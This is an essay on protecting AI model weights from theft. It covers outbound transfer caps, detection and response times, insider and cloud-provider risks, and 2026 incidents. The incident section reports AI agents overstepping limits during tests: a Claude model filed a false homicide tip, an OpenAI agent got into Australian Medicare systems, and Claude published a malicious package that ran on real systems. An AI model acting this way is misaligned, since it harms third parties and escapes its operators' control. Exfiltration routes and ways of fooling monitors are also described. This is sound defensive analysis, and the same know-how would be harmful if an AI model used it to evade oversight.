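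Hackers already use AI models extensively without having to steal them. In most of the operations covered by Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One group, which Anthropic lists under Russian espionage, had an AI-assisted system that automatically rebuilt its hacking tools whenever security products detected them.

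To address this route, a company has to control who can run the model and what they do with it. Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive coding inside the Weight Enclaves, so nobody can write a new program there and run it without prior testing. That makes it harder to start an unauthorized copy. The authorized copies can still be misused because they have to answer requests from the rest of the network, so the company also needs to monitor those requests and be able to cut them off.

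### Secrets small enough to say aloud

Most secrets are far too small for a cap to protect. The table compares some illustrative secrets with a 1.5 TB copy of a model, under a cap of 10 GB a day.

| What the attacker takes | Assumed size | Compared with the weights | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 16-character password | 16 bytes | 94 billion times smaller | 0.1 milliseconds |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | 47 billion times smaller | 0.3 milliseconds |
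| A research idea in 100 words | 600 bytes | 2.5 billion times smaller | 5 milliseconds |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 MB | 750,000 times smaller | 17 seconds |
| The weights | 1.5 TB | – | 150 days |

The research idea does not need a network connection at all, since someone could explain it over the telephone in about 40 seconds.

A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), examines how to protect such ideas. It finds no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal. Some ideas are training systems that need tens of thousands of lines of code. Others fit in a few sentences, such as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Experts told RAND that an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. There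 is therefore no natural "size defense" of the kind that protects weights.

A thief who steals model weights has one working model immediately, while a thief who steals a training method must first supply chips, data and engineers but can then use it to improve every model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who obtained two years of new methods could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing.

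Passwords and keys are the easier of these secrets to protect, because a company can make a stolen one useless. Anthropic rejects sensitive requests from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials, and makes privileged cloud users log in again every hour. A company can also replace a password once it discovers the theft. Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips to keep their encryption keys in a separate store that the rest of the computer cannot read.

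A company cannot do this with an idea. The main remedy that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalization, which means dividing up the research so that few people know all of it. Their framework has five levels of protection, and the cost rises steeply:

- At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- At level 3, the company formally defines the compartments and controls access to each.
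- At level 4, it encrypts them separately.
- At level 5, which might hold off the most important operations of the most capable states, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Remote work on protected ideas ends, the company restricts travel, and some staff may live on site.

Researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so the strictest rules would obstruct the work they are meant to protect. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, similarly warns that research may slow down when fewer people look at each problem. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong protection was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about when it was worth it.

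Brundage also points out that people move between companies all the time and bring secrets with them. In October 2026, OpenAI alleged in court that a former employee had taken confidential product files to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. OpenAI says the employee sent more than a hundred files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, some on June 2, the employee's last day. It says it learned of this through a forensic investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit against it. Apple said that as of October 12 it had been unable to find any confidential OpenAI information, and the court has made no findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026). If the allegation is true, more than four months passed between the employee's last day and the court filing, far longer than any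 plausible cap would have delayed the transfer.

Such a loss is also hard to prove. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

### People who can lift the limit

An employee with authority over a limit can raise or remove it without any technical attack. If someone persuades the administrator that an urgent job needs a transfer limit of 1 TB a day instead of 10 GB, the time needed to steal the weights falls from 150 days to 36 hours. An employee who agrees to carry a drive out of the building avoids the limit entirely. The attacker may offer money, make threats, or pretend to be the administrator's boss.

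The evidence on how easily attackers can do this is mostly expert judgement. At a RAND workshop in May 2025, specialists in AI and security consistently ranked recruiting and manipulating people as the top threat. They considered social engineering (tricking staff into helping) feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000. They were assessing the theft of research ideas, but the same methods could work on an administrator who controls a cap.

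Thiergart and colleagues respond with a two-person rule. Two people must approve sensitive operations on protected models or on the keys that protect them, and for operations on the weights, at least one must be a "custodian" with the highest of five sensitivity levels. An organization can enforce the rule by splitting a key between the two people so that neither can act alone. It also decides which other commands need two people, and raising the outbound cap should be one of them.

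How much a second person helps depends on how many people have the authority. Suppose the attacker can approach all n of them, and each independently has a chance p of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the chance that at least two agree is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

| People with authority | Chance that each agrees | Attack succeeds if one is enough | Attack succeeds if it takes two |
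|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 50 | 10% | over 99% | 97% |

These figures don't account for the chance that a person who refuses will report the approach, which lowers the risk, or that one convincing forged order will deceive both people at once, which raises it. A far more persuasive attacker would increase p, and a second signature would then help much less unless very few people can give one.

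The other way to reduce p is to choose trustworthy people. The draft SL5 standard has applicants fill in a private version of the US government's background form. At the top two levels, it adds interviews with the applicant and references. It repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months. But Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether companies can do it well enough without government help. They are also unsure how closely companies can monitor their staff in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

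Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights, but its AI Safety Level 3 protections are not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The company says defending against them would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

Employees cannot override the cap if the link is physically unable to exceed it, just as they could not override the time lock in Great Barrington. The SL5 draft still leaves an opening, because staff may have good reasons to carry weights out of an enclave on encrypted drives. An attacker who has the key may then only need to redirect one drive.

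### Copies held elsewhere

A floor on breach time at one building protects only the copies stored there. RAND, citing news reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, says that one or arguably two leading models had permanently leaked by 2024. Meta had given its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. A cap at the developer's data centre would not have delayed either leak.

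Cloud services now create many more copies of model weights. Customers can use Anthropic's main commercial models directly or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the servers that run the models must hold the weights. In late 2025 this led to a public dispute about whether Anthropic was keeping its security promises.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, started it with a post on the site. The promises were in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued as follows:

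1. The policy promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams.
2. Anthropic's weights sit in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could alter the access records.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

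Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely but possible. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied, "We do extend ASL-3 protections to all of our deployment environments." He said Anthropic had made no exceptions for cloud providers and that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that a May 2025 update to the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern.

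This moved the argument to the meaning of "insider". Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, thought the word naturally covered people with authorized access at partner companies, and doubted that executives there would want to steal the weights. Habryka and everyone he had asked had understood it to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broader reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people from the company's promises, while readers would have expected 50 to 100.

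Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to weights. He had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with that authorization, and could not explain why the policy referred instead to access to "systems that process model weights". He guessed that people with access only to the machines would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but he was not confident. Habryka thought many of them could do it. Anthropic's February 2026 report still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems.

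Habryka seems right that the wording was unclear, and most readers would probably not expect "insider" to include another company's executives. But the definition only determines what Anthropic promised. Breach time depends on whether a provider's staff can read the weights, and outsiders cannot check Clinton's assurance.

The technical remedy is to keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the AI chip, so that access to the rest of the server reveals nothing useful. Thiergart and colleagues require this but report that commercial chips do not yet fully provide it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and vendors do not claim that their commercial designs resist physical attacks. The protection is therefore weakest against people who can open the machine, including the provider's own technicians.

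Encryption works better for backups and for drives in transit, because nobody needs to run a model from them, but the company must then protect the key separately. Companies can also keep fewer copies of the weights. Anthropic uses technical controls to block anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter.

### Which floors apply to which routes

The table compares these routes with ordinary theft of weights over a network, assuming the attacker already has the access each route requires. A dash means the floor adds no useful delay.

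| Route | Outbound cap | Air gap | Hardware rate limit | Duration of physical actions | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights out over the network | Hours to months | Years for 1 TB, by covert channel | Prevents a remote increase in the cap | – | The floor itself |
| An outsider using the model in place | – | Until data next crosses the gap | – | – | Monitoring and shutdown |
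| The model acting inside on its own | – | – | – | – | Monitoring and shutdown |
| Copying a password or key | – | Seconds to days, by covert channel | – | – | Making it useless elsewhere |
| Passing on a research idea | – | – | – | – | Compartmentalization |
| Persuading someone to raise the cap | – | – | Time to install a faster link | – | Two-person approval |
| Persuading someone to carry out a drive | – | – | – | Minutes, for someone already inside | Two-person access and searches |
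| Taking weights from a provider's server | – | – | – | Travel to the site, if not already there | Encryption outside the chip |
| Taking an encrypted backup or drive | – | – | – | Travel to wherever it is | Separate protection of the key |

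## What the delay is worth to the defender

Slowing a theft prevents it only if someone stops the thief in the time gained. The delay must therefore be long enough for the defender to notice the attack and respond.

### Time-based security

Winn Schwartau, an American security writer, proposed measuring computer security in units of time in *Time-based security explained* (1998), and developed the idea in a book the following year. He recalled in Times Higher Education that he and a colleague had worked it out on bar napkins in Warsaw while their hosts were five hours late. The rule is that a system is secure if

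P > D + R

where P is the protection time (how long the defences hold), D is the detection time (how long the defender takes to notice the attack) and R is the response time (how long the defender then takes to stop it).

Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewellery shop. The window breaks at the first blow, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second and the robbers expect the police in two minutes, so they have 121 seconds to steal what they can. On a computer network, it might take 10 seconds for the alarm to go off, two minutes to notify someone, five minutes for that person to get to where they can act, and two minutes to fix the problem, for a total of 9 minutes 10 seconds. Schwartau admits that the real figures can be much worse and that notification alone can take 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

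Schwartau set P, the time a defence lasts, to zero for computer networks because nobody could measure it against a new attack. A physical floor is an exception because the defender can calculate it in advance. In 9 minutes 10 seconds, a thief could send about 690 GB over a link of 10 gigabits per second, but only 0.6 GB under a cap of 100 GB a day.

Quick detection is not enough if nobody is ready to respond. In February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked it and told air traffic control, so D was close to zero. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss fighter escort, because the Swiss Air Force did not start work until 8 a.m.

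### Why delay before the alarm does not help

Engineers who protect nuclear sites have a similar rule. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021), only delay after the first detection helps the response. Guards cannot respond to an intruder they don't know about.

Suppose a thief spends 20 days working through a company's network and then 10 days sending out the weights. The only alarm monitors outgoing traffic and goes off two days into the transfer, so the defender has eight days left. If better software security made the first stage take 40 days, the whole attack would take 50 days instead of 30, but the defender would still have eight. In Schwartau's formula, the extra 20 days increase P and D equally. An alarm that went off five days into the original first stage would leave the defender 25 days, without slowing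 the thief.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010) recommends putting detection near the perimeter and delay near the target. An outbound cap fits this advice because sending the weights out is the last stage of the theft.

Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, uses the term "critical detection point" for the last point on the intruder's path at which detection still leaves enough time to respond. If the transfer takes 10 days and the response takes three, the alarm has to come before the end of day seven.

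The calculation gets worse for the defender if the thief can change speed. Sandia's designers assume that intruders stay hidden until someone detects them and then stop trying to hide. Under a cap of C, a thief who needs a quantity Q and has already sent an amount S when the defender notices needs at least

(Q − S) / C

to finish. Under a cap of 100 GB a day, a 1.5 TB copy of a model takes at least 15 days to steal. But if the thief has quietly sent 10 GB a day for 90 days, 900 GB is already gone, and the remaining 600 GB can follow in six days. A response that takes a week would be too late, even though the floor is more than twice as long.

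### Three speeds of theft

In their work on checking a model's answers, Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts that finish before people can intervene, thefts that take days or weeks, and thefts so slow that the model may be worthless by the time they finish.

In one example of a fast theft, 10,000 servers each send out an equal share of a model's weights. For a 1 TB model, each share is 100 MB and takes 80 seconds to send at 10 megabits per second. No security team could react in time, so the defender needs measures that work without a person, such as a cap on the servers' combined traffic or a device that automatically cuts the outbound connection. Capping each server separately would help much less.

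A theft that takes days or weeks gives defenders time to act, but they need an alarm, someone on call and the authority to disconnect a service that may be earning a lot of money. Schwartau recommends that management approve specific reactions to specific alarms in advance, so the person on duty can act first and call the managers afterwards.

For a very slow theft, the defender may not need to notice anything. If L is the time until the model is no longer worth stealing, a floor T gives enough protection when

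T > D + R or T > L

For a thief who wants a good general model, L may be only a few months, because free models are not far behind the best closed ones. L may be longer for a thief who wants the model for a particular harmful task, because the model does not get worse at that task with age. Even then, the theft adds less danger once anyone can download a model that does the task equally well.

Without detection, only a cap that tight can provide protection, because checking the model's answers slows only thieves who want to stay hidden.

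### How long companies took to notice in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 give real values for D and R. None was a theft of weights, but they show how long leading AI companies took to discover that something had gone wrong.

A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, and used the models for work outside their assignments. The Next Web reports that the access lasted several weeks and, for about two of those weeks, included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors took no weights or customer data.

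If "several weeks" means three, Anthropic took more than 300 times as long to notice the problem as to contain it. Cutting the response to 45 minutes would have shortened the whole period by less than 0.2%.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it did no further harm while it went unnoticed.

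On June 18, an OpenAI model got into four Australian government systems, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

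Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the access in mid-August and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on September 10. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they read it on September 11. They told Australia's signals intelligence agency on September 15 and first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22. OpenAI says it had planned to send a full account after finishing its investigation, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

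The table adds the three cases in which Claude models reached real companies' systems during tests. Its dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Incident | Time to notice | From noticing to stopping | From noticing to telling those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors using Anthropic's models | Several weeks | 90 minutes | Not reported |
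| Claude in three companies' systems | Roughly three months for the earliest | Same day | Four days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Over two months | The website had already filtered it out | Under three weeks |
| OpenAI's model in Australian systems | About two months | Not reported | About four weeks |

Only the first two of these times normally count towards D + R. The time to tell others matters when someone else has to act, for example if a cloud provider notices a theft but only the AI company can switch off the model. Under a cap of 100 GB a day, an attacker could send out 1.2 TB in the 12 days between OpenAI's email and the agency's first request for details.

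Detection was slow partly because nobody was looking. Anthropic found all three of its test incidents within a day of starting to review records of 141,006 test runs. It began that review only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident two days earlier. OpenAI found the Australian access during a review prompted by the same incident. The two affected companies that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

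Automatic systems were much faster. In one of the test incidents, Claude published a malicious software package to a public registry. The registry's security system removed it after about an hour, but by then the package had run on 15 real systems.

A floor of one day, typical for a public AI service, is much shorter than these times. It would have run out long before anyone noticed the contractors, and so would the 11 days that lossless compression might provide. A laboratory that sends out only 10 GB a day has a floor of 150 days for a 1.5 TB copy, which is longer than any of the delays in the table. But Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off on some platforms for eleven months, more than twice as long. According to The Next Web, the setting that turned them off also turned off logging, so the company could not have found the problem in its usual records.

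These cases may overstate how long a theft of weights would go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of incidents like the false tip as minimal, and companies presumably monitor what leaves their weight servers more closely than the forms a small model fills in. The cases could also understate the time, because any list of known incidents leaves out those that nobody has noticed yet.

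### A facility with four ways out

Suppose a laboratory wants to protect a model that a thief could compress to 1.5 TB. Data can leave by four routes, and the security team needs 12 hours to stop a theft after detecting it.

| Route | Minimum time to steal 1.5 TB | Time to notice | Time to notice and stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main connection, capped at 100 GB a day | 15 days | 2 days | 2.5 days | Stopped |
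| Maintenance link, 100 megabits per second | 33 hours | 1 hour | 13 hours | Stopped |
| One 250 GB drive of results each week | 35 days | Up to 90 days, at a quarterly audit | Up to 90.5 days | Stolen |
| Radio leakage, 1,000 bits per second | 380 years | Never | – | Too slow to matter |

The weak point is the weekly drive, although it takes longer than either network connection. The maintenance link is the fastest route, and so sets the breach time, but its alarm works well. The laboratory can afford one improvement:

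| Improvement | Direct effect | Can the thief still succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the cap on the main connection | 15 days becomes 30 | Yes, by drive |
| Make the maintenance link ten times slower | 33 hours becomes 14 days | Yes, by drive |
| Respond in one hour instead of 12 | All responses are 11 hours faster | Yes, by drive |
| Shield the building against radio | 380 years becomes longer | Yes, by drive |
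| Audit the drives every 30 days | Drive theft stopped within 30.5 days | Not by any single route |
| Check every drive before it leaves | Drive theft stopped at the first drive | No |

Slowing the maintenance link increases the facility's breach time tenfold but does not change the outcome. The monthly audit stops a theft that uses only the drives, even though it does not slow any route.

The audit still fails against a thief who combines routes. Starting just after one audit, the thief can take five drives in 28 days, a total of 1.25 TB. The thief can send the last 250 GB over the maintenance link in about five and a half hours, well under the 13 hours the defender needs to stop the transfer.

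To cover such combinations, the laboratory has to add up what could leave by every route before it stops the theft. For routes with a steady capacity, the condition is

C₁ × (D₁ + R) + C₂ × (D₂ + R) + ... < Q

If staff reliably catch any stolen data on the drives, the thief has only the two network links and radio. The main connection can carry at most 250 GB in its 2.5 days, and the maintenance link at most 585 GB in its 13 hours. Radio adds almost nothing. The total of 835 GB is a little over half of what the thief needs.

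This result depends on the size of the copy. If 430 GB is enough for the thief, the maintenance link can carry all of it in less than ten hours, and checking the drives no longer protects the model. Slowing that link then becomes essential, although it was useless before.

### What a low limit costs

The most obvious drawback of a tight cap is slower service. Suppose a service's traffic runs at 1.5 times its average for 12 hours of the day and at half its average for the other 12. If the cap is 1.1 times the average, unsent answers pile up all day, and by evening a new answer has to wait about four and a half hours. To avoid this, the cap has to be at least 1.5 times the average. For a service that sends out 1 TB a day from a 1 TB model, the higher cap reduces the floor from about 22 hours to 16. The company could keep some of those six hours by moving less urgent work to the night.

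Training across several sites conflicts with a cap more directly. An update to every number in a model is about as large as the model itself, unless the company can compress it much further than the weights. If two sites exchange a full update once a day, the cap must let a model-sized file out every day, so the floor on breach time falls to a day or less. Delivering the updates physically, as the draft SL5 standard suggests, would avoid this.

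Security work also takes people away from other projects. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026 and paused most new features while they worked. After the July incidents, it also paused some riskier training for several weeks. This effort covered much more than outbound traffic, so it doesn't measure the burden of a cap alone, but it suggests that tighter security can noticeably slow a company down.

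A company with growing traffic will face constant pressure to raise its limits. Suppose it starts with a 150-day floor and needs 60 days to notice and stop a theft. If it raises the limits by 10% every month, the tenth increase brings the floor below 60 days. No single increase looks dangerous, and each one keeps customers or researchers happy.

One way to resist this is to calculate the cap from the time the defender needs:

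C < Q / (D + R)

For a 1.5 TB copy and 60 days, this gives a cap of 25 GB a day. Anyone who wants a higher cap has to show that the company can notice or stop a theft sooner. The cap should be lower if data can also leave by other routes.

### An attacker nobody notices

A far more capable attacker might be able to hide indefinitely. D would then be infinite and no floor could exceed D + R, so delay might seem worthless against the attackers who matter most.

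Delay is still worth something even if nobody notices the theft, because a hard cap limits the loss per day. With a cap of C per day, at most C × t can leave in t days. If the cap is 10 GB a day, an intruder who has been inside for 30 days has taken at most 300 GB, a fifth of a 1.5 TB copy. The company can rely on this limit without knowing whether there is an intruder, provided that the cap works and covers every route.

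This only postpones the loss, since the whole copy could be gone on day 150 unless something else ends the theft first. If the company replaces the model and deletes the old weights after 120 days, the thief has at most 1.2 TB. That might not be enough to run the model, although a thief with a lot of computing power might be able to repair the partial copy. The intruder could also keep sending data from a copy hidden inside the building, so the company would have to wipe the storage as well.

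A longer theft also gives the defender more chances to notice it. But in their estimates, Brown and colleagues treat each day as an independent chance of detection. This is probably wrong for a very capable attacker, because someone who has found a way to fool a monitor can usually keep fooling it.

The 2026 incidents suggest that the more useful chances come from elsewhere. An outsider told Anthropic about the contractors, and one company's disclosure led it and a competitor to search their old records. An attacker who has defeated the monitoring system may not be able to prevent events like these. They happen at irregular times, so a floor of several months is much more likely to last until one occurs than a floor of a few days.
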